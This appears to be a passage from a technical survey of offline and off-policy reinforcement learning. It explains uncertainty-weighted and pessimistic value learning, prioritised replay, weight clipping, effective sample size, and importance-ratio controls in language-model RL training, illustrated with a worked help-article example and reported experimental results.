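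The problem cannot arise if each member trains on its own target and the program subtracts the standard deviation only at the end. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that with shared targets, the estimate meant to be cautious was too optimistic in 221 of 1,000 simulations. Each simulation had only 25 transitions, with 60 numbers describing each state and action, so the result shows that the failure is easy to produce but not that it is common in practice. Their method keeps the networks separate, and it beat earlier methods by a wide margin on difficult mazes. Ensembles that share parameters to save computation did well on simple tasks but failed on the hard ones.

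Deng, Fu and colleagues argue in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are poor early in training, so a policy that relies on them from the start will exploit their errors. They therefore keep the policy close to the logged actions at first and gradually relax this restriction.

A large log does not guarantee low uncertainty. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of an operator who must decide when to replace a deteriorating machine. A cautious operator always replaces it early, so even years of records contain little about how an old machine performs.

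### Giving uncertain examples less weight

Giving noisier data less weight can make an estimate more precise. Suppose two independent measurements of the same quantity have error variances of 1 and 9. Their plain average has a variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5. *Inverse-variance weighting*, which weights each measurement in inverse proportion to its variance, gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and reduces the variance to 0.9² × 1 + 0.1² × 9 = 0.9.

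Noise is also unequal in value learning. *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that the noise in the target r + γQ(s′,a′) differs between states and actions even when the environment is deterministic, because it depends on the policy's choice of a′. *Regularization and Variance-Weighted Regression Achieves Minimax Optimality in Linear MDPs* (2023) proves a guarantee for variance-weighted value learning in problems with linear structure, and derives from it a weighted loss for deep Q-networks.

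Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic (UWAC), the method of Wu and colleagues, is designed for fixed logs. Its loss for each logged transition is

[c / Var Q(s′,a′)] · (Q(s,a) − r − γQ(s′,a′))²

where Var is the dropout variance and c is a constant. If the policy's choice a′ is unlike anything in the log, the target is a guess and the transition counts for less. The method trains the policy with the same kind of weight, and it limits 1/Var to at most 1.5. It builds on BEAR, an earlier method that keeps the policy's actions close to the logged ones.

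On 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, UWAC averaged 73.7, compared with 53.5 for BEAR. The training curves suggest that overestimated Q-values explain the gap. When BEAR learned to control a simulated hand, its performance usually peaked early and then fell as its Q-values climbed far above the returns it achieved. An overestimated target raises Q, which in turn raises later targets. Giving uncertain targets less weight broke this cycle. Dropout without the weights performed worse than BEAR, so the weights evidently matter.

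The gains on human demonstrations came mostly from one task. UWAC scored 65.0 at twirling a pen, against −1.0 for BEAR and 34.4 for behaviour cloning, but no more than 10.7 on any of the other three tasks. Wu and colleagues also claim state-of-the-art results on all the other hand datasets, but in their own table behaviour cloning beat UWAC by 56.9 to 45.1 on a dataset that mixed human pen-twirling with attempts by a cloned policy.

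SUNRISE uses a milder weight and was built for online learning, in which the agent keeps collecting new data. Lee, Laskin and colleagues (2021), in *SUNRISE*, train five agents and multiply the loss for each transition by

w = sigmoid(−T · SD of Q(s′,a′)) + 0.5

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the standard deviation (SD) is across the five agents, and T sets the sensitivity. The weight is 1 when the agents agree, about 0.77 when T times the SD is 1, and never below 0.5. No transition can therefore lose more than half of its influence.

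After 200,000 steps, SUNRISE raised the average return of a simulated walking robot from 300 to 1,237 and that of a four-legged one from 980 to 1,502, while a running robot hardly improved. These gains also reflect a second component that encourages exploration. To isolate the effect of the weights, Lee and colleagues added random noise to the rewards during training. Removing the weights then slowed learning and lowered the final returns. Replacing them with random numbers between 0.5 and 1 also gave worse results in the one environment where the team tried it, so smaller updates alone do not explain the benefit.

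*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies the principle to language models that learn from a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate a response. The method shrinks a response's advantage when the reward model's prediction interval is wide. This is also online learning, since the language model generates new responses throughout training.

### Simulated data and the WIMLE lemmas

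Some methods learn a model of the environment and train the policy partly on simulated transitions. Errors accumulate as a simulation goes on, so its later steps are less reliable. Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, give every real transition a weight of 1 and every simulated one

w(s,a) = 1/(σ(s,a) + 1)

where σ is the standard deviation of the predicted outcome across seven models and several random samples from each. They support this weight with two lemmas.

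The first lemma is that weighting state-action pairs does not change the value that training converges to, as long as all weights are positive and Q can take any value for each pair. Suppose the targets y for a pair have mean μ(s,a), and the program minimises the average of w(s,a) · (y − Q(s,a))². The weight is the same for every target of that pair, so it multiplies the whole sum of squares without changing where its minimum is, which is at Q(s,a) = μ(s,a).

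The second lemma, which concerns how quickly training converges, is the classical Gauss–Markov theorem. If Q is linear in known features and the errors in the targets are independent with mean zero and variances σᵢ², then weights proportional to 1/σᵢ² give the parameter estimates the smallest variance of any linear unbiased method.

WIMLE's weight follows the lemma only loosely. When σ rises from 0.1 to 2, the optimal weight 1/σ² falls by a factor of 400, whereas 1/(σ + 1) falls by a factor of 2.7. σ also includes both kinds of uncertainty, which Aghabozorgi and colleagues defend on the grounds that noise makes regression less precise whatever its source. But a model trained on too little data tends to make the same error every time it simulates a situation. Those errors don't average to zero, so the lemma fails where epistemic uncertainty is highest. Smaller weights can still help there,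 because they give any real transitions from similar situations more influence.

The experiments support the weights in online learning. On the difficult task of teaching a simulated humanoid to run, a version with all weights set to 1 learned more slowly, and early in training it could do worse than a version that used no simulated data. With the weights, extending the simulations from one step to six improved the results, and eight steps did no serious harm. This comparison covers one task with five random seeds. The agent also gathered real data throughout training, which corrected the model's mistakes in the states the policy visited, whereas learning from a fixed log lacks this correction.

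### What a weight cannot do

The first lemma also shows a weakness of weighting by uncertainty. In the help-article log, the only target for C is 1, so any positive weight on that record gives Q(C) = 1. A small weight slows the learning of this wrong value but does not correct it. In a network that generalises, a small weight also gives other examples more influence on the estimate, which may or may not make it more accurate.

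The lemma does not cover UWAC or SUNRISE, because their weights depend on the next state and action. Suppose an action leads equally often to a familiar situation worth 4, with weight 1, and an unfamiliar one with weight 0.5. If the unfamiliar situation has an estimated value of 10, the learned average is (4 + 0.5 × 10)/1.5 = 6 instead of 7. This caution helps if the 10 is an overestimate. But if the unfamiliar situation is a crash worth 0, the learned average is 4/1.5 ≈ 2.7 instead of 2, and the action looks safer than it is. Rare situations in driving logs are often dangerous, so this kind of weight can cause the most important risks to be underestimated.

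Weights also have nothing to act on for unlogged actions, and a Q-network's estimates for those are often the ones that mislead the policy.

Weights are clearly useful against corrupted records, such as typing errors or deliberate tampering. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) measures how much two candidate value functions can differ on one record while nearly agreeing on the log as a whole, and gives the record a smaller weight if that difference exceeds a threshold. With one natural setting (α = 0.5 in the paper's formula), the single record of C would get a weight of 1/2 and all the others would keep a weight of 1. False records do the most damage where there are few other records to offset them, and the paper proves that these weights limit that damage. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*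 (2024) uses similar weights to learn a model of the environment from a fixed log, then adds pessimism as a separate step.

### Pessimism changes the value

A pessimistic method subtracts the uncertainty from the estimate. Bai and colleagues train on the target

r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − κU(s′,a′)]

where U is the standard deviation across the ensemble and κ sets the strength of the penalty. They found this insufficient, because the log still provides no training for the values of unlogged actions. Their method therefore samples actions from the current policy in logged states and trains Q(s,a) towards Q(s,a) − κ′U(s,a), with its own constant κ′. The penalty is small for an action close to the logged ones, so the policy can still choose that action if its estimated value is high.

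Deng and colleagues explain why subtracting uncertainty helps. A learner that picks the highest estimate tends to pick an action whose value it has overestimated, and the largest overestimates occur where data are scarce. Suppose the penalty U is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere. The penalised values are then never too high. A policy that maximises them falls short of the best policy by at most

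2 · Σ γᵗU(sₜ,aₜ), averaged over the states and actions of the best policy

This bound includes only the uncertainty along the best policy's path. In the help-article problem, the learner therefore needs to estimate B accurately, but not C.

The size of the penalty depends on how a method combines the networks' estimates. SAC-N, a common offline method, uses the lowest estimate for each action. Suppose one network's estimates for two actions are 10 and 0, another's are 0 and 10, and the policy takes each action half the time. The lowest estimate for both actions is 0, so SAC-N estimates the policy's value as 0, although the average under either network alone is 5.

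Epistemic Robust Soft Actor-Critic (ERSAC), by Chenreddy and Delage, considers the actions together. For each state it builds a set of plausible value vectors, with one value per action, and scores the policy by the worst vector in the set. A rectangular box around all the networks' estimates reproduces SAC-N. The convex hull, which contains only averages of the networks' estimates, gives 5 in the example. An ellipsoid gives

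Σ π(a|s)μ(a) − Υ · √(πᵀΣπ)

where μ(a) is the mean estimate, Σ in the second term is the covariance matrix of the estimates, and Υ sets the size of the ellipsoid. This is the policy's mean value minus a multiple of its standard deviation, so errors that cancel between actions do not add to the penalty.

All the experiments used fixed logs, some of them from behaviour policies that Chenreddy and Delage had trained to seek or avoid risk. These are average scores, where 100 is a reference policy:

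| Task and size of log | SAC-N | Ellipsoid | Behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| River crossing, smallest | 47 | 60 | 5 |
| River crossing, largest | 99 | 100 | 5 |
| Lunar lander, 1,000 steps | 69 | 97 | 89 |
| Lunar lander, 100,000 steps | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Pole balancing, 1,000 steps | 76 | 79 | 90 |

The ellipsoid helps most when data are scarce, as expected if the improvement comes from handling epistemic uncertainty better. But on the smallest pole-balancing logs, neither method performed as well as the policy that produced the data. ERSAC also trains all its value estimates on a shared pessimistic target, so Ghasemipour and colleagues' warning applies to it.

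Few studies compare uncertainty weights directly with uncertainty penalties. *Puzzle it Out* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does so using fixed logs of simulated robots whose parts are controlled by separate agents. Its model predicts the next state in two ways, and the distance between the predictions is the uncertainty u. Within limits, the program samples a simulated transition with probability proportional to e^(−u). On medium-quality data, the scores for three robots were 1,302, 1,436 and 2,805 with this sampling, compared with 1,133, 1,245 and 2,539 when the program subtracted u from the rewards instead.

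Li and colleagues suggest that the penalty fails when the model already underestimates the reward. That may be right, but both versions used a form of conservative Q-learning, which already lowers the estimated values of unlogged actions. The experiment therefore compares adding a weight with adding a penalty to a method that is already pessimistic, and it does not show that a weight alone can replace a penalty.

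### Training more on uncertain examples

Online agents usually store their experience and train on it repeatedly. *Prioritised replay* draws some stored transitions more often than others, typically in proportion to the size of the agent's last prediction error on each. A known flaw is that random outcomes keep the error large even when the agent has nothing more to learn from them. If a slot machine pays out at random, for example, the agent keeps replaying those transitions however well it knows the average payout.

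Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay (UPER), the method of Carrasco-Davis and colleagues, replaces the prediction error with an estimate of how much the agent would learn:

priority = ½ · log(1 + epistemic variance / aleatoric variance)

The formula comes from a simple Bayesian problem. If the agent's belief about an average has variance E and each observation has noise variance N, one observation reduces the belief's variance to EN/(E + N). This lowers the logarithm of the standard deviation by ½ log(1 + E/N), which is the information gained. The priority therefore increases with epistemic uncertainty and decreases with random noise. Using epistemic variance alone did not work well in practice.

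Carrasco-Davis and colleagues first tested UPER on five slot machines whose payouts all averaged 2 but had standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. Ordinary prioritised replay sampled the noisiest machines too often. UPER learned the averages more accurately, and nearly as well as an ideal method that used the true errors. On 57 Atari games, with three random seeds per game, UPER also had a higher median score than an otherwise identical ensemble that prioritised by prediction error.

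Both experiments were online, and the slot-machine test depends entirely on this. Each time the program replayed a machine, it received a new payout, which replaced the old one in memory. Replaying a record from a fixed log gives the same outcome every time. In the help-article log, the variances above give priorities of 0.006 for each record of A, 0.019 for each record of B and 0.144 for the one record of C. The program would draw the record of C about 13% of the time instead of 1%, and every draw would repeat the same satisfied customer's outcome.

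Training more on uncertain examples can still help offline if the data are good but the network has not fitted them yet. A rare record of braking on ice may be accurate but hard to learn, and repeating it would then reduce the error, though it would not show whether the outcome was typical. Dividing each update by the example's sampling probability, as prioritised replay commonly does, can limit the side effects of repeating some examples more than others. When applied in full, this correction keeps the average update the same as under uniform sampling, so the priorities affect the speed and noise of learning but not its goal. Using the priorities as weights without the correction would make the policy imitate C more often.

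SUNRISE combines the two uses online. It gives uncertain targets less weight in training, and it explores by preferring actions with a high value for the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. An offline learner cannot gather new data, so it can use only the first method, and reducing the influence of uncertain values is the safer default for a fixed dataset.

### Combining advantage and uncertainty

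A penalty can enter the policy's training through the advantage weight. For the help articles, the estimates from the uniform prior are 0.34, 0.65 and 0.67 for A, B and C, with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.09 and 0.24. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 0.28, 0.56 and 0.43. V cancels within a single state, so each record can have a weight of exp(penalised value/β). At β = 0.1, the total weights are

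A: 75 × e^2.84 ≈ 1,285
B: 24 × e^5.62 ≈ 6,640
C: 1 × e^4.31 ≈ 74

The policy therefore chooses A, B and C with probabilities of about 16%, 83% and 1%. The table compares this with other ways of weighting the same records at the same temperature. "Certainty" stands for 1 divided by the epistemic variance.

| Weight on each record | A | B | C | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty alone | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.37 |
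| Observed success rate, exponential | 5% | 44% | 51% | 0.41 |
| The same, multiplied by certainty | 22% | 67% | 12% | 0.54 |
| Estimate from the prior, exponential | 11% | 85% | 4% | 0.61 |
| Estimate minus one standard deviation, exponential | 16% | 83% | 1% | 0.61 |

Weighting by certainty alone does worse than cloning, which has a success rate of 0.41, because the action with the most certain estimate is a poor one. Multiplying the advantage weight by certainty reduces C's share of the probability but also moves probability back to A. The prior makes the largest difference because it lowers the estimate for C from 1 to 0.67 before any penalty. At this temperature, the penalty does not improve the success rate.

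The penalty becomes useful as the weights get sharper. Without it, C has the highest estimate by a small margin, so the policy would come to favour C, but only at temperatures below about 0.004. With the penalty, B stays ahead of C at every temperature, and β = 0.05 gives a true success rate of 0.66. C's penalised value of 0.43 is still more than twice its true success rate of 0.2, so a penalty of one standard deviation does not satisfy the condition behind the bound from Deng and colleagues. The policy still does well because the penalty only has to bring C's value below B's.

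If articles really did have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the prior assumes, choosing C, which has the highest unpenalised estimate, would give the best result on average. Subtracting uncertainty makes sense if the prior makes the estimates for rarely tried actions too high, or if a loss matters more than an equal gain. But if C were in fact an excellent article, the penalised policy would almost never show it, and the log would never contain enough data to reveal the mistake.

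Errors in the uncertainty estimate can make the penalty harm the policy. Suppose every member of an ensemble with no prior fits C's single success exactly, so the ensemble estimates C's value as 1 with no uncertainty. The penalty then leaves C's value unchanged but lowers the values of the well-tested articles A and B to 0.28 and 0.57 because of ordinary sampling error. At β = 0.1, C gets 72% of the probability and the true success rate is 0.32, compared with 0.41 for the same weights without a penalty.

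Overestimating uncertainty causes a different problem. If the estimates come from the prior but the program uses a standard deviation of 0.3 for B instead of 0.09, B's penalised value falls to 0.35. The policy then chooses A 59% of the time and B 38%, and the true success rate drops from 0.61 to 0.45, only slightly better than cloning.

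## When a few rare examples dominate training

At a temperature of β = 0.1, a single satisfied customer determines about half of the learned policy in the help-article problem. The one record of C has a weight of 330, while each record of B has about 12 and each record of A has 0.42. The effective sample size is

644.6² / 112,443 ≈ 3.7

So although the log has 100 customers, the policy is based on about as much evidence as four equally weighted customers would provide. The reason the weight is so large determines whether this is a mistake.

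### Three causes of a huge weight

An example can get a huge weight because the behaviour policy rarely took its action, because the learner overestimates the action's value, or because the action really is excellent.

Rarity raises importance ratios directly. If the target policy always shows C, C's record gets a ratio of 100, whether or not the customer was satisfied. A model can also make an action look rare by underestimating its probability, which probably explains the weight of nearly 10¹⁵ in Rhee's stroke registry. Rarity affects advantage weights only indirectly, through advantage estimates, which can be far from the truth when they are based on few records.

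An example can get a high advantage weight because its action is excellent or because the action's advantage is overestimated, and it may not be possible to tell which from the log. C's record would have a weight of 330 whether C satisfied every customer or only one in five, and the effective sample size would be 3.7 in both cases. Effective sample size measures how concentrated the weights are, but not whether the heavily weighted examples should have that much influence.

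### Why the highest estimates contain errors

Overestimation is common among large weights even when the estimates are right on average. Let q(a) be the true value of an action and q̂(a) its estimate, with errors that average zero over many possible logs. Call the truly best action a* and the action with the highest estimate â. In any one log, q̂(â) is at least q̂(a*). The average of q̂(a*) is q(a*), and no action has a higher true value than a*. Therefore

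average of q̂(â) ≥ q(a*) ≥ average of q(â)

On average, the estimate for the chosen action is at least as high as its true value, and it is higher if errors sometimes make the wrong action look best. This bias arises even when each individual estimate is unbiased, because an action is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated.

The bias grows with the number of actions. If all actions are equally good and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 10 estimates is too high by 0.15 on average, and the highest of 100 by 0.25. The bias is also worst where data are scarce. Suppose the company had 20 articles like C, each with a true success rate of 0.2 and a single record. The chance that at least one of those records is a success, which would give its article an estimated success rate of 100%, is 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%.

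A learner can remove this bias by using one part of the log to choose the action and another to estimate its value. Errors in the second part didn't influence the choice, so they still average zero. But this requires at least two records of the action, so it doesn't work for C, which has only one.

### What the exponential does to an error

Advantage weighting does not simply pick the highest estimate, but the exponential comes close to doing so when β is small. If the estimated advantage is A + e, where e is the error, the weight is

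exp((A + e)/β) = exp(A/β) · exp(e/β)

At β = 0.1, an error of +0.3 therefore multiplies the weight by e³ ≈ 20, and an error of −0.3 divides it by 20. If the two errors are equally likely, the average weight is about ten times too large. C's observed success rate is 0.8 above its true rate, which multiplies its weight by e⁸ ≈ 3,000. With the true rate and the same V, its weight would be 0.11.

The effect on the effective sample size has a simple formula when the estimated advantages follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The mean weight is then proportional to exp(σ²/2β²) and the mean squared weight to exp(2σ²/β²), so in a large log

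n_eff / n ≈ exp(−σ²/β²)

The effective sample size is 37% of the log if σ equals β, 1.8% if σ is twice β, and about 0.01% if σ is three times β. Estimation errors contribute to σ, as do real differences between actions, so a log in which every action is equally good can still produce extremely concentrated weights.

### Capping the weights

The usual remedy is weight clipping, which replaces each weight w with min(w, c) for a cap c. Peng and colleagues used it in advantage-weighted regression because occasional very large weights could make the gradients explode. Clipping also changes which policy is optimal under the training objective.

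Their cap of 20 cuts C's share to 6% and raises the effective sample size from 3.7 to about 30. The policy now chooses A 9% of the time and B 85%, and its true success rate rises from 0.41 to 0.61.

Now suppose that C does satisfy every customer. The log and the weights are unchanged, but the uncapped policy succeeds 82% of the time and the capped one 66%. The cap helps if C's true success rate is below about 63% and hurts if it is higher. Capping therefore relies on the assumption that most actions with huge weights are worse than the log suggests. The selection argument makes this assumption reasonable when there are many rarely tried actions, but it can still be wrong about any one of them.

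The cap also slows the response to new evidence. At β = 0.1, every advantage above 0.1 × ln 20 ≈ 0.30 gets the same weight. If C kept succeeding, the capped policy would need ten records of C before it chose C more often than B. With those ten records, it would choose C 51% of the time, compared with 91% for the uncapped policy.

A cap also changes the effect of the temperature. At β = 0.05, the weights of B and C both reach 20, and the result is close to a hard filter. The policy chooses B 94% of the time, and its success rate is 0.64, compared with 0.21 without the cap.

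### The bias of a clipped importance ratio

For importance ratios, the bias of clipping has an exact formula. The uncapped estimate of a policy's value is right on average, so the cap shifts it by the part of the weight that it removes:

bias = −Σ μ(a) · max(0, ρ(a) − c) · q(a)

The earlier target policy shows A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and C's ratio is 40. A cap of 10 lowers the average estimate by 0.01 × 30 × 0.2 = 0.06, from 0.45 to 0.39, but it also reduces the standard error with 100 records from 0.19 to 0.09. The cap is worthwhile because the typical total error, counting both bias and noise, falls from 0.19 to 0.11.

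As the log grows, the noise shrinks but the bias from capping stays at 0.06, so beyond about 820 records the uncapped estimate is more accurate. A fixed cap that suits a small log can therefore be too strict for a large one.

The direction of the bias depends on the sign of the rewards. When rewards are positive, clipping underestimates the value of a policy that relies on rare actions, which is a cautious mistake. When rewards are negative, as with costs or injuries, clipping leaves out part of the harm, so the policy looks safer than it is.

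### Concentrated weights in goal-conditioned learning

Concentrated weights sometimes accompany good policies. *Beyond Success Rates* (Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) reports this for offline goal-conditioned learning, where the log contains no rewards and the policy receives a goal g as well as a state. During training, a state that the agent reached later in the same trajectory serves as the goal for its earlier actions.

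The study compared four algorithms that estimate advantages differently but train the policy with the same exponential weighting, capped at 100. GCIQL, a goal-conditioned version of implicit Q-learning, uses Q(s,a,g) − V(s,g). GCIVL uses the increase in V from one state to the next. Quasimetric RL (QRL) uses the reduction in a learned distance to the goal. Contrastive RL (CRL) uses a score for how likely an action is to lead to the goal, compared with a baseline for the state.

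For each algorithm and task, the team trained policies with 64 combinations of learning rate and temperature, using five random seeds for each combination. The table shows two of the four tasks. In AntMaze-M, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a medium-sized maze, and in Scene, a robot arm manipulates objects. "Effective share" is the effective sample size divided by the number of examples, averaged over all settings. "Best success" comes from the best setting. The correlation is between effective sample size and return, so a negative value means that more concentrated weights went with higher returns.

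| Algorithm | AntMaze-M: effective share | Correlation | Best success | Scene: effective share | Best success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | 0.33 | −0.86 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| GCIQL | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| GCIVL | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| QRL | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

On AntMaze-M, more concentrated weights went with much higher returns for CRL but had almost no relation to returns for the other three. GCIQL had the most concentrated weights in both tasks, with the highest-weighted 5% of examples holding about half of the total weight on AntMaze-M and 56% on Scene. Its best success rate was the lowest of the four on AntMaze-M and the highest on Scene.

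A low effective share is less worrying in a large log. In a log of a million steps, a share of 0.14 corresponds to 140,000 equally weighted examples, far more than the 3.7 in the help-article problem. Individual updates are noisier, since a batch of 256 examples is equivalent to only about 36 equally weighted ones, but later batches contain different examples.

### What the correlations cannot show

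The learning rate may explain the correlation of −0.86. A good learning rate helps value learning, which improves the policy and may also make the estimated advantages differ more between actions, concentrating the weights. The correlation therefore does not mean that concentrating the weights would improve CRL. In a simple linear model, the logarithm of the learning rate explained 65% of the variation in CRL's success on AntMaze-M, and the logarithm of the temperature setting explained 3%.

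Töpperwien and colleagues still found a correlation of −0.81 with success after adjusting for the learning rate. The adjustment assumes a straight-line relationship, but a learning rate can be either too low or too high. For GCIQL, the same adjustment gave a correlation of +0.45, so its more successful settings tended to have *less* concentrated weights.

The researchers divided training into four phases and started every setting in a phase from the best model of the previous one. For CRL, low effective sample size in one phase predicted success in the next, with correlations between −0.76 and −0.79. This timing doesn't show that one caused the other, because each setting kept its learning rate and temperature in every phase, and a common cause would produce the same pattern. The researchers present these results as descriptive, not causal.

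The Scene result is also limited because the table pairs an average concentration with the success of the single best setting. However, GCIQL's average success over all 64 settings was 0.64, so its good results were not confined to a few unusual settings. The results show that a policy can succeed even when its training weights are concentrated. Measuring the effect of concentration would require training policies with different caps or temperatures while keeping the advantages fixed.

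The team recomputed the weights with other caps, without retraining. Lowering the cap from 200 to 20 raised GCIQL's effective share on Scene only from 0.10 to 0.18. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of examples with a weight above zero. A cap reduces the largest weights but does not raise the smallest, so when most weights are close to zero, even a strict cap leaves the effective sample size low.

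### Normalising, dropping and softening

Other controls can produce the same effective sample size as a cap but lead to a different policy. These include dropping every example whose weight exceeds a threshold, raising the temperature β, and normalising the weights within each batch to sum to 1. The table shows the effect of each control on the help-article log, with β = 0.1 except where β is the control.

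| Control | Effective sample size | A | B | C | Success if C's true rate is 0.2 | Success if C always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 5% | 44% | 51% | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Cap at 20 | 30 | 9% | 85% | 6% | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Drop weights above 20 | 30 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Raise β to 0.2 | 35 | 33% | 55% | 12% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Normalise in batches of 10 | 31 | 15% | 76% | 9% | 0.57 | 0.65 |

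Raising the temperature does worst in both cases. It biases the whole policy towards cloning, including the choice between A and B, for which there is plenty of evidence. Dropping large weights does best if C is poor, but it ignores C even if C is excellent. Adding more records of C would not change this as long as each one's weight still exceeded the threshold.

Normalising weights within each batch reduces C's influence. With random batches of ten records, C appears in about one batch in ten. It gets about 92% of the weight in that batch, but every batch has the same total influence, so C gets only about 9% overall. This bias shrinks as the batches grow, and with a single batch of all 100 records C's share is 51% again.

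Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, treat this bias as an error to correct. They train one agent from a fixed log to perform many tasks, and normalise its advantage weights within each batch, which gives a bias of order 1/n for a batch of n examples. To reduce the bias to order 1/n², they divide each weight by the sum of the *other* weights in the batch, then normalise again. They report slightly but consistently better results.

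However, the correction makes large weights larger. In a typical batch of ten that includes C, it raises C's share from 92% to about 99%. This brings the weights closer to the exponential formula, which is an improvement only if the advantages are accurate. If a record's advantage is high because of luck, the original bias was useful because it kept that record's weight smaller.

Another option is to normalise the advantages by dividing them by their standard deviation σ before taking the exponential. This has the same effect as setting β equal to σ, and gives an effective share of 0.37 if the advantages follow a bell curve. When Töpperwien and colleagues recalculated their weights this way for three of the tasks, all 12 averages were below 0.37, ranging from 0.09 to 0.36, which suggests that the advantages have more extreme high values than a bell curve. GCIQL's share on Scene rose from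 0.12 to 0.30, while GCIVL's fell from 0.51 to 0.17. Much of the difference between the algorithms' original weights therefore came from the scale of their advantages.

Replacing each advantage with its rank, scaled from 0 to 1, avoids extreme values. The weights then range from 1 to e ≈ 2.7, and the effective share is 0.92 for any large dataset. But ranks discard the size of the differences, so a negligible advantage and a decisive one can get nearly the same weight. The study did not train policies with either kind of normalised advantage.

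### Step sizes that follow the effective sample size

A program can also leave the example weights unchanged and take a smaller training step when a few examples hold most of the weight. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this while training language models to solve problems. The model keeps generating new answers instead of learning from a fixed log. Training continues while slower answers are still being written, which saves time, but the model may have changed several times by the time an answer is used.

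Importance ratios correct for this delay. The ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its *tokens* (words or word fragments), so it has the same long-horizon problem as the ratio for a trajectory. In the experiments, the effective sample size collapsed shortly before training failed. A few answers dominated the updates, the model moved abruptly away from the version that had generated them, and accuracy fell.

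The method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), sets the learning rate for each batch to

η · √(effective share of this batch / effective share with up-to-date answers)

The square root comes from a common rule for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size, with the effective sample size in place of the number of examples. If the effective share falls from 1 to 0.04, the step shrinks to a fifth of its normal length. VCPO also caps the ratios at 8 when computing the gradient, but uses the uncapped ratios to measure the effective sample size. It also subtracts a baseline from the rewards, and chooses that baseline to minimise the variance of the weighted gradient.

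The table compares VCPO with ordinary synchronous training, which waits for answers from the current model. VCPO could train on answers up to ten updates old for the first two tasks and up to two updates old for the last, a set of competition problems for which the model could use software tools. All runs used a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Task | Synchronous accuracy | GPU hours | VCPO accuracy | GPU hours |
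|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 38.4% | 143 | 41.9% | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 72.0% | 134 | 71.6% | 93 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 420 | 27.8% | 169 |

Training saves time by not waiting for answers, and VCPO keeps it stable. Training remained stable even with answers up to 128 updates old. On AIME, it also saved time by needing 220 updates instead of 300.

Huang and colleagues also tested simpler controls. Caps of 2 and 8, applied to whole answers or to single tokens, delayed the collapse at best. Dropping answers with large ratios sometimes removed nearly all of them, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from. Cutting the learning rate to one-tenth made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Each of VCPO's two main components improved on the cap alone, and the combination worked best.

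Scaling the step preserves the direction of each update but adds a bias across updates, because batches that contain a huge weight get smaller steps and the examples in them lose influence. In the help-article log, with batches of ten and plain gradient descent, this rule would reduce C's share from 51% to about 39%. The bias is milder than the cap's, but the rule also protects much less against a lucky record.

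Small steps would probably help less with a fixed log. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a small step limits the damage until better data arrive, but training on a fixed log uses the same rare record again on every pass.

### Caps that follow the effective sample size

Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, let the effective sample size set the cap itself. Their method, P3O, calculates a ratio ρ for each token instead of each answer. If e is the effective share of the tokens in a batch, then

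- the weight on each token is min(ρ, e), and
- a penalty of strength 1 − e pulls the policy towards the behaviour policy.

When the ratios are all 1, e is 1 and neither control has any effect. If e falls to 0.6, tokens with ratios of 5 and 1 both get a weight of 0.6, while a token with a ratio of 0.3 keeps its weight of 0.3. The penalty has a strength of 0.4 at this value of e.

The main test used a model with 8 billion parameters that generated its answers in a faster, less precise number format than the one used for training. The two versions therefore gave slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The comparison method was GRPO, a standard algorithm that stops a token from affecting the update once its ratio has moved too far in the direction that its advantage favours. GRPO used a fixed range and no other correction for the mismatch. These are average accuracies over five sets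 of mathematics problems, computed from the published results:

| Method | Before training | After 15 iterations | After 30 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10.1% | 21.7% | 1.0% |
| P3O | 10.1% | 21.5% | 23.1% |

P3O avoided the collapse but did not learn faster before it. Each result comes from a single run. In a separate comparison with a 4-billion-parameter base model, P3O scored between the best and worst GRPO settings on every set of problems. It therefore seems to save some tuning but not to outperform a well-tuned fixed range.

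Fakoor and colleagues acknowledge that both the cap and the penalty add bias. The cap reduces the influence of actions that the new policy favours, and the penalty pulls the new policy towards the behaviour policy. The bias does little harm when the behaviour policy is a recent copy of the same model. If the log were full of poor decisions, however, the penalty would pull the new policy back towards them, most strongly when the ratios were most uneven.

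Any method that relies on the effective sample size is also subject to its errors. Fakoor and colleagues warn that a batch can miss the rare examples with large ratios and so appear more reliable than it is. In the help-article problem, the effective sample size was 5.9 for the target policy that shows C 40% of the time. If the log had contained 76 records of A, 24 of B and none of C, the effective sample size would have been about 34, even though the log would have contained no data on an article that the policy often shows.

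Wrongly recorded probabilities can also hide a mismatch. In another experiment, the team changed how randomly the model chose its tokens, but the recorded probabilities did not include that change, so neither the ratios nor the effective sample size reflected it. GRPO collapsed with both more and less random sampling, while P3O collapsed only with less random sampling. P3O cannot have avoided collapse under more random sampling by detecting the change.

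## What a trained network makes of the weights

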